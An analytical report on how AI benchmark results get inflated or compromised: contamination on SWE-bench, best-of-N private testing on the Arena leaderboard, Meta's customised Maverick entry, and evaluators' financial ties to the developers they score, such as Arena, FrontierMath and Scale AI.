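Anthropic kept reporting scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. There's AI For That's list of published scores, *SWE-bench Verified*, includes the company's own figure of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. A table in R&D World (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card, gives scores for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June, of 95.0% and 95.5% on Verified and 80.0% and 80.3% on Pro. Anthropic dated its system card for Claude Opus 5 July 24, 2026, sixteen days after OpenAI disowned Pro, and coverage of that launch again gave scores on both benchmarks.

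Other developers kept using Verified. Alibaba reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May, and Steel.dev, another site that collects scores, lists 79.0% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

These companies had no duty to accept a competitor's judgment of a shared test, and not all independent groups dropped it immediately. Vals AI kept running Verified on new models, then stopped, saying that scores were too close to the maximum to be useful. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but keeps the results up. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. If the 82 tasks OpenAI identified are flawed, the share is at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

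### None of 41 releases met a strict standard

A reader could make better use of a contaminated score if the developer also reported how much of the test was in the training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, an October audit of 41 releases from 17 model families, Islam and Zaman (2026) found that none met the standard for reporting this overlap. All 41 were models whose weights anyone can download, so the audit does not cover closed models such as Claude or GPT.

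The standard comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers, and allows no partial credit. A developer must report the overlap for every test of ability whose results it publishes, and explain the general method. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 describes a search for runs of eight matching tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the results for key benchmarks. But some of those results are missing, and the report does not cover every test, so it scores zero, the same as a report that never mentions contamination. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that a developer they score zero may still have published useful partial information.

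The zeros also don't establish concealment. The sample's 14 open-source releases scored zero too, even though their developers gave outsiders the training data or enough information to rebuild it, so anyone with enough computing power could look for leaks. Those developers had little to gain from hiding an overlap that others could find, so the work involved or neglect is a likelier reason. The same reasons could apply to developers who keep their data private, but those developers may also have something to hide, and the audit can't show which explanation is right.

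### The cost of cleaning alone

Suppose developers A and B have equally good models. Each model would score 60 without leaks, and leaks add five points. Each developer can publish the raw score of 65 or a cleaned score of 60.

| | B publishes its raw score | B publishes its cleaned score |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes its raw score** | 65 and 65: a tie | 65 and 60: A ranks first |
| **A publishes its cleaned score** | 60 and 65: B ranks first | 60 and 60: a tie |

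If buyers look only at the ranking, A does better by publishing its raw score whatever B does. If B publishes a raw score, A ties instead of coming second. If B publishes a cleaned score, A comes first instead of tying. B is in the same position, so both publish raw scores. They tie, just as they would if both had cleaned their scores, but their customers now think both models are five points better than they are.

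Let V be the value of ranking first, and suppose that a tie is worth half of V and second place is worth nothing. A developer that cleans its score loses V/2 whether or not its rival does the same. Cleaning is worthwhile only if the developer gains more than V/2 in trust by publishing the cleaned score, which requires buyers to distinguish it from a poor one.

If B's model has the larger leak, A might rank first once both scores were cleaned, so A would want cleaning to become the rule. But A can't clean B's score. It can clean its own and fall further behind, cast doubt on B's, or stop using the benchmark, which would let it avoid publishing its lower, cleaned score.

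In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 4.7, and a week later OpenAI reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz pointed to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement, where the company said that its "memorization screens" had flagged some of the tasks and that Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 without them. The announcement did not give the number of flagged tasks or the score without them. OpenAI pointed out the problem with Anthropic's score in its own release but, as ddxgz noted, did not disclose whether GPT-5.5 also showed signs of memorization. R&D World compared the two models in a table with the raw scores and the note "Memorization concern".

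Anthropic's assurance concerned its own earlier model, which had scored 53.4% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. It did not cover Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5, which is about 42 of the 731 tasks. If Anthropic had counted flagged tasks as failures, as in the harsh rescoring that put ERNIE last, losing more than about 42 passes would have put Opus 4.7 behind GPT-5.5's raw score. If Anthropic had instead excluded flagged tasks from the total, erasing the lead would have required excluding about 100 tasks, assuming Opus 4.7 had passed them all. The published information doesn't show whether the actual number of flagged passes was near either figure.

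Even a developer that wants to be fair would have trouble presenting a cleaned score. Anthropic copied its competitors' published figures into its June system card (Digital Applied, 2026), so a cleaned score for its own model would have appeared beside raw scores for everyone else's.

### Other reasons to keep or drop a benchmark

The two-developer game explains why a company might report a score it knows is contaminated. It does not prove that any company reasoned this way, and there are more innocent explanations.

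One reason is that removing test material from training data is hard. A developer that excluded the projects behind SWE-bench would lose good code to train on. Companies can also lose track of what they trained on. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrongly stated that the only puzzles it had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, were those in the public training set. It corrected the card on launch day because the training data had also included the public test set. Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on that test set with scores on puzzles that it had not trained on.

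Technical difficulty helps explain why leaks happen and why most developers can't measure them exactly, but it explains the Opus 4.7 footnote poorly, because Anthropic had already run its screens and identified the suspect tasks. Anthropic trusted those screens enough to make a claim about Opus 4.6, though it may have thought them too unreliable to support a published score, since they might flag tasks that the model could solve anyway. It also wasn't avoiding the subject, since it had discussed contamination on these benchmarks in its report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

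Developers may also keep an old benchmark so that people can compare new models with old ones. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, made a related argument in kmdupree's forum thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The top score on Verified was 93.9% by then, and he said models below that level still had room to improve. That is a fair defence of the test for weaker models, though leaks could still account for part of a rising score.

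Comparisons between companies were unreliable even without leaks, partly because scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both figures are larger than the six-point rise that had puzzled OpenAI. Developers also did not always run the same tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A company that keeps its own setup fixed can still compare its models with each other, so the comparison defence is stronger in that case. But the wish to compare only justifies continuing to publish the raw score, and a cleaned score could go in the next column.

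The least flattering explanation is that developers drop a test when they stop doing well on it. In February, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, AI Stats lists GPT-5.2 at 55.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2% and Opus 4.5 at 52%. The switch moved OpenAI from slightly behind to slightly ahead, but the gap on Verified was less than five tasks, and the setups differed. A summary of an interview with OpenAI's Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, puts Gemini 3 ahead of OpenAI's models on SWE-Bench Pro. If OpenAI had that comparison in mind, it recommended a test on which its own models trailed.

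The timing in July looks worse. OpenAI disowned SWE-Bench Pro the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, when GPT-5.5 was more than 20 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark. But OpenAI was not the first to criticize it, as VentureBeat had already reported Datacurve's argument that models had seen the solutions in training. Datacurve had its own interest, because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE.

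Even if the flaws are real, the timing could be self-serving, because a company may look harder for flaws in a test that it is losing. The outcome of the July audit can't show why OpenAI began it, but internal records could if they showed when it began and whether OpenAI already knew GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Giving up a benchmark while leading on it would be better evidence of good faith. On the scores that developers had published, OpenAI was behind both times it gave up a benchmark, while Anthropic led on both benchmarks in June and kept reporting them.

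## Leaderboards that let developers publish their best entry

Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes, avoids some of the problems with fixed tests because visitors bring their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak. But Arena lets developers privately test several versions of a model before deciding which one to release. The public sees the chosen version's score, usually without learning how many others the developer tested.

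A high place on Arena is valuable. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called Arena one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and wrote that people were using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

University researchers opened the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for the better answer. Each contest is called a battle.

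A simple count of wins would punish a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves for ranking athletes and video-game players. It gives every AI model a strength, β, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, and Arena converts them into ratings:

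rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

Only the differences between ratings matter. Two models with the same rating should each win half of their battles against each other. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

The method can compare two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as they have opponents in common. But it assumes unbiased sampling, meaning that the votes in the calculation are a fair sample of the votes each model would get. Arena corrects some departures from this assumption. In March 2026 it began turning some of the site's ordinary chats into battles, and it noticed that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that a term for each bias was added to the calculation in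 May. The changelog lists no correction for a developer who enters ten versions and keeps the best.

### The gain from picking the best of N

Suppose a developer enters N equally good versions, each with a true rating of μ. Their measured ratings will still differ, because each version gets different questions and different voters. The standard error, σ, is the typical size of the random gap between a measured rating and μ. For closely matched models it is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

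With two versions, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the higher rating is on average 0.56σ above μ. With N versions, the highest rating falls below some level x only if all N ratings do. The probability of that is F(x)^N, where F(x) is the probability for a single version. Averaging over this distribution gives

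expected best rating = μ + σ × a,

where the factor a depends only on N.

| Equal versions tested | Factor a | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A developer with 27 equally strong versions that each receive 1,000 votes should expect its best rating to be 22 points too high. A rival that enters a single model that is truly 10 points stronger will still finish behind roughly four times out of five.

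A reader who checks the error margins before comparing two models can still be misled. With a standard error of 11 points, the 95% margin is about ±22 points. The true rating of a single entry falls below that range 2.5% of the time, but when a developer publishes the best of 27 equally good entries, the probability rises to 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%.

### Luck fades, but a good fit with the voters lasts

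After a developer releases the winning version, more people vote on it, and these new votes played no part in choosing that version. If the developer chose it after n votes and m more arrive, the expected error from luck shrinks to n/(n + m) of its original size. An error of 22 points from the first 1,000 votes falls to 11 points after 1,000 more votes, or to about two after 9,000 more. If Arena threw out the old votes at release, the bias would disappear immediately.

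Real versions aren't equal, though. A developer near the end of a project usually has several candidates trained with different data or settings, and one may write better code while another writes friendlier answers. Willison noted that Arena's voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, so a version can gain votes through its style alone.

Let τ be the spread of the versions' true ratings, meaning the ratings they would have after endless voting. The measured ratings then have a spread of √(τ² + σ²), and the expected gain from picking the best is

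a × √(τ² + σ²).

A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain lasts, because voters do prefer the chosen version. If τ is 20 points and σ is 11, the best of 27 versions should score about 46 points above the average version. New votes will remove 11 of those points and leave the other 35.

Whether those 35 points count as inflation depends on what the reader thinks a rating measures. LMArena defended this kind of selection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025): "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." That is reasonable if the buyer wants what Arena's voters want and gets the version those voters chose. But a buyer who wants accurate legal summaries gains little from a version that won because voters liked its bullet points. The comparison between developers is also unfair if one could test 27 candidates and another, with an equally good set, had to guess which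 one voters would like.

### Who tested 27 versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using records of two million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that the study began after Cohere thought, in late 2024, that one of its models was appearing in too few battles. When Cohere's staff asked the organisers why, they learned that some developers were testing several versions in private.

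To count these versions, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves, which many did. The researchers attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and seven to Amazon, and found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. They found none from academic labs.

A model's answer about who trained it is only rough evidence, and the researchers could not identify the developers of 14 models. The three months they studied came just before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta was probably testing more models than usual. But LMArena's reply did not dispute the figure of 27.

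It did dispute the accusation of favouritism. It replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the system could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But some of those nine were part of the study, and the researchers wrote that Cohere had never entered private versions before the study.

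LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple versions. So the published rules had not spelled this out. A small developer could have read them and still entered only one model, while Meta entered 27. That is unequal access in practice, even if LMArena would have let the small developer test more if it had asked.

### Two tests with Cohere's own models

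The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not tell how many points Meta gained. They tested the method with Cohere's models instead. First they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Nine models ranked between those two.

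LMArena objected that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, since their error margins overlap. LMArena was right that noise could explain the gap. With standard errors near 11 points, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise.

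The margins for the two versions of the larger model also overlap slightly, but that doesn't prove the versions are equal. The gap between them was 38 points, and the published margins imply that chance alone would usually keep it under about 34, so the versions probably did differ in how much voters liked them. The size of the lasting gain depends on how much a typical developer's versions differ, and one pair is far too little to estimate that.

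### Why the estimates ranged from 11 to 100 points

When the paper came out in April 2025, The Decoder reported the paper's estimate that a developer could gain around 100 points by testing ten versions. The estimate came from a simulation and, by the formula above, requires the versions' measured ratings to have a spread of about 65 points. LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the result followed from their choice. It put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

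The researchers later revised the simulation. The newer text and its appendix give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, although a summary box still gives the original figure of 100. The abstract for the NeurIPS conference, where they presented the work, omits the simulated gain. The 100-point figure should therefore not be quoted as a finding.

LMArena's estimate of 11 points is close to the 14 points in the table for 50 equal versions. It is a fair estimate of the gain from luck, but it leaves out any real differences between the versions, which the revised simulation includes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a spread of about 27 points, which is plausible given the 38-point gap between Cohere's two versions. Nearly all of that gain would last, because it comes from finding the version that voters prefer.

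The two sides were therefore estimating different things. LMArena was right that new votes remove the luck and that the first simulation exaggerated the effect. But a developer with many private entries still has an advantage over one with a single entry, as the researchers argued, and LMArena's figure leaves out most of it.

### More battles also mean more data

Each battle sends a visitor's question to the developers of both models, if they run the models on their own servers. A developer therefore collects more questions by entering more versions. Arena can also send a developer more questions by showing its models more often. On the busiest days in the sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the most frequently shown model from Reka, a small company, appeared in 3.3%.

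*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google received 19.2%. It estimates that 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often make those models. It also adjusts its ratings for how often each model appears. This may keep the ratings fair, but the developers with the most battles still get the most questions. LMArena was more successful in correcting the paper's first version, which put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard. That figure left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. LMArena counted both kinds and got 40.9%.

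Old questions are useful to developers because visitors ask some of them again. In a sample of questions sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 were asked again word for word in January 2025. A developer that trains on one month's questions is therefore training on part of the next month's test, much as if a benchmark had leaked.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model to see how much Arena data could help. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, using GPT-4o as the judge.

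| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell slightly. The extra training on Arena data evidently made the model better at Arena's kind of question but not more knowledgeable.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain anything like 112% (the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9) on the real leaderboard. The objection is fair, because ArenaHard's rankings match Arena's closely for ordinary models, with a correlation of 98.6%, but may match them less well for a model trained specifically on Arena's questions. The researchers seem to have accepted the point, since they attribute the gain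 to ArenaHard in the conference abstract but had attributed it to "the arena distribution" in the earlier one. The experiment still gives developers a good reason to want the data.

The researchers also found that Arena was dropping models without announcing it. Of the 243 public models, 205 averaged ten battles or fewer over about seven weeks in March and April 2025, but Arena's software listed only 47 as retired. Open models were dropped more often than closed ones. Dropping models can distort the rankings because visitors' questions change. If visitors start asking for more code, a retired model that is good at code can't earn the extra wins, and the ratings of its former opponents shift too. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of them from June 2025.

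### The Maverick that Meta ranked and the one it released

In the cases so far, the developer at least releases the version that won. But in April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick went straight to second place on the leaderboard, surprising people who had tried it and thought lower-ranked models were better. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, an article from the time, explains that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it gave to users.

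The entry's name was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", so Meta had not completely hidden the difference. But most people reading a leaderboard would assume that they could use the model in second place. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect". They added that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the ordinary version to the leaderboard, where it did much worse, according to The Decoder.

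The score was accurate for the experimental version that Meta entered but inflated for the model it released. More votes can't fix an error like this, because another 100,000 would only give a more precise rating of a version that the public can't use.

Yann LeCun's 2026 admission that Meta's team used different models for different benchmarks suggests that the problem went beyond Arena. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 on conversation and 60 on coding, and another scores 60 and 80. A developer that reports the better result on each test can publish 80 and 80, though neither version scores 80 on both. As quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, LeCun did not name the benchmarks, so his remark doesn't show how many of Meta's published scores this affected.

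Arena was the evaluator, and its rules had allowed the entry. It had reasons to keep large developers happy, and it has since become a company with investors and paying customers. But the statement reads as if the organisers had misjudged what Meta would do, and there is no evidence that they listed the model because they stood to gain.

### Should developers be able to withdraw a score?

Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish the score of every version a developer tests, including versions it never releases. They also proposed that each developer disclose how many versions it has tested, and that Arena set the same limit on that number for every developer.

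LMArena first responded that its rules already prevented developers from reporting their highest test score: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison was right to find this disappointing. The rule stops a developer from publishing the score of one version and releasing another, as Meta had done, but a developer can still look at 27 scores and then release the model with the highest one.

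A full ban would have drawbacks. Developers use private tests partly to find out whether an unfinished model is any good, and fewer would do so if every failure stayed on public record. Arena's visitors would lose early access to new models, which many of them enjoy. Arena would also lose a large part of its activity. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with a little over 400 public models. And a determined developer could get around the ban by paying its own raters to compare versions before entering one.

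Willison asked for a simpler change, a note beside each top model giving the number of versions its developer had tested and the scores of the ones it didn't release. Even the number alone would help, because a reader who knew that a model was the best of 27, with about 1,000 votes for each, could look up the expected gain from luck in a table like the one above and subtract it from the model's score. Arena already has the number of versions tested and could publish it without asking developers for it.

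Arena could also remove the luck by ranking a newly released model only on votes cast after its release. It has done something similar at least once. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, although it gave no reason in the changelog. Starting again would delay a reliable rating for a popular model by a few weeks at most. Developers would still get the lasting gain from choosing the version that voters like best, so the number of versions they tested would still be worth publishing.

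Arena has adopted neither the ban nor the note. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows developers to test several versions anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before the test ends. They can't stop the test of a model that is already public. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

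The policy has improved in other ways. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously, and it removes the mark after enough new votes. This covers more models than LMArena promised in its reply, where it planned to mark a score only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. But LMArena also promised a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and the current policy only requires "enough". Even 2,000 might be too few, because if Arena also keeps 2,000 votes from before the release, half of the expected boost from luck is still in the score when the mark is removed.

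Arena also has a rule that would have covered Maverick. A developer that wants a model ranked shortly before its public launch must confirm in writing that the version submitted is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Outsiders may now have less data for checking all this. In 2025 LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. Under its current policy, it promises "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". That might still include all of the public votes, but LMArena no longer guarantees this. It did not promise under either version of the policy to publish the ratings of models that developers had withdrawn.

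## Evaluators paid by the companies they score

Arena sells testing services to the developers it ranks. Other evaluators take commissions from developers, sell them training data, or rely on them for early access to models. These evaluators can lose income or access by publishing a bad result, even if the developer never makes a threat.

### What an evaluator could lose

| What the evaluator receives | Example | What a bad result could cost |
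|---|---|---|
| Fees for private tests | Arena's paid analyses of developers' models | The client's next order |
| A commission to build a benchmark | OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | The next commission |
| Payment for training data | Scale AI, which also publishes rankings | A data contract that may be worth far more than the ranking |
| Free access to models | METR's unpaid test of Mythos 5.2 | Early access to the next model |
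| Grants | Coefficient Giving's support for the research group Epoch AI | Usually little, if the funder has no model to sell |
| Investment | Meta's stake in Scale AI | The goodwill of a part-owner |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that a developer controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or invites one to work unpaid, because the test happens only if the developer wants it.

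An evaluator paid a flat fee earns the same whatever it finds, but a flat fee for this year's test doesn't guarantee a contract for next year's. Dave and colleagues mention minimum conditions that outside evaluators proposed in 2025, which cover pay that depends on the result, access to models, and when evaluators should step aside.

Grants avoid most of this. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that money for single projects can pay for a good evaluation but not for a permanent team that follows models from one update to the next. An evaluator between grants may have to ask developers for money or computing power.

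An alarming result can also be good publicity, as with GPT-6 Astra's high hacking score. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results go in the system card. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might therefore exaggerate dangers as well as downplay them.

### Who pays for the tests in system cards

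*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

There aren't many outside evaluators to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, along with a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

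Their funding comes largely from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and the mapping found it significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. That is unsurprising, since funders choose causes they care about, but it still leaves an evaluator with few other funders to turn to if it falls out with one. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz makes up roughly 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. This is a real dependence, but it differs from depending on OpenAI or Google because a charity doesn't need a particular model to score well.

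The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments from developers. It also starts from documents that developers write, so it excludes any outside test that a developer leaves out of its system card, even if the evaluator published it elsewhere. Outside evaluators do publish elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* drew on 248 third-party sources, compared with 186 release reports from developers. The mapping therefore shows only that system cards include few outside tests, and outside testing may be more common overall.

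The share of evaluations is also a poor measure of their importance, because a quick internal check and a month of outside testing may each count as one evaluation.

### Arena's first $100 million

LMArena had no revenue while it was a university project, according to the research firm Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. When LMArena announced in April 2025 that it was becoming a company, it said it had not fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It raised $100 million from investors the next month.

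In September, LMArena's *AI Evaluations* introduced a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors, samples of the visitors' feedback, and agreed delivery dates. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

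Some of this money comes from the companies at the top of the leaderboard. Felicis, a venture capital firm that invested in Arena, wrote that "the world's leading model developers" use the paid service. Their share of the money isn't public, and Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, gave no breakdown of the customers in the note *$100M in eight months*.

Customers pay for what they use, so a developer annoyed by its ranking could order fewer tests. It wouldn't have to cancel a long contract, which might raise awkward questions.

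In March, the description of an episode of TechCrunch's *Equity* (2026) podcast called the companies that Arena ranks "also their backers". SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) list venture capital firms, the University of California's investment arm, and the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell as investors, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These lists may be incomplete, but the conflict of interest that can be documented involves Arena's customers.

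Arena tries to keep its sales separate from its scoring. In 2025, it promised to evaluate every released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Its policy from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires ranked models to be publicly available and lists no requirement to buy anything. Arena also says anyone can inspect its ranking code.

Even if these rules work perfectly, paying customers might still rise up the leaderboard. A developer that buys a detailed breakdown of where its model loses votes can train the next version to lose fewer, without anyone tampering with the score. The new version may be better or, as with private testing, may only fit the preferences of Arena's voters more closely. Small developers may not be able to afford the service, although Arena has promised flexible pricing for open-weight models and nonprofits.

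In February 2026 Arena also announced a programme that funds independent academic research on AI evaluation. The field needs the money, but researchers who hope for a grant from Arena have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

### FrontierMath and the sponsor nobody mentioned

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. But an Ars Technica article from that month, quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said the question set was kept secret "so that AI companies can't train against it".

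*Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath* reports that Epoch disclosed the funding on December 20, 2024. OpenAI announced a record score for its new model, o3, at about the same time. Epoch did not yet explain who owned the problems or who had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and some complained.

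Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the launch of o3.

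The contract therefore protected Epoch's right to publish a bad score but not its right to say who had paid for the test. The contract would still have let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote on the forum that "we should have negotiated harder".

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. A developer with the solutions can also gain from them without training on them, by privately scoring every version of its model and releasing the one that does best, much as developers have done on Arena. Epoch's account contains no evidence that OpenAI did either.

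As a safeguard, Epoch planned a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have, but it was still finalising the set when it published the clarification. A model that did much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50 might have learned the solutions to those 250.

Testing on 50 problems can reveal only a large leak. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of the problems in both sets without having memorised any solutions. Chance alone would often produce a gap of several points between its scores on the two sets, and only a gap of about 13 points would be clear evidence of a difference. The formula for leaks gives a gain of c(1 − q), so a 13-point gain at q = 0.25 means c = 0.17. The model could have memorised about 40 of the 250 solutions, and Epoch might well have missed it.

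OpenAI remained a client and commissioned harder problems, but Epoch has many other sources of money. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with every large donation. Coefficient Giving, through which most of Moskovitz's money reaches AI research, gave about $47.8 million of the donations with published amounts, and all other donors together gave about $2.2 million. Epoch doesn't publish what the developers paid. If their contracts are small next to the grants, Epoch could afford to lose any one of them, but it would be relying on a single charity for that independence.

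The page also discloses that Epoch invests in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a wider portfolio. Those investments might give Epoch a mild interest in good news about AI, but they give it little interest in any one developer's score.

Disclosing funding takes little effort once an evaluator is free to do it. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath results, tells readers in one sentence that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those it tests. The same sentence would have been enough for readers in November 2024.

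### Companies that sell both training data and rankings

Scale AI sells data that developers use to train their models. It also publishes leaderboards that rank those models, using private questions and its own expert judges. Keeping the questions private makes leaks less likely, but outsiders then have to trust the company.

Bansal and Maini, in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), argue that there are two problems with trusting a data seller to rank its customers' models. The seller has a financial reason to please those customers. Even if it ignores that reason, its judges may prefer models trained on its data, because those models have learned to answer the way its experts do.

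They tested the second problem by simulating two data companies, with GPT-4o playing the experts at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the experts at the other. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two trained models' responses to 805 new questions, none of which had leaked.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
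|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

When GPT-4o judged two models on an Arena-style scale, it scored its own company's model seven points ahead, while Claude scored the same model 81 points behind. A customer choosing between the two models would see a near tie in GPT-4o's scores and a clear winner in Claude's.

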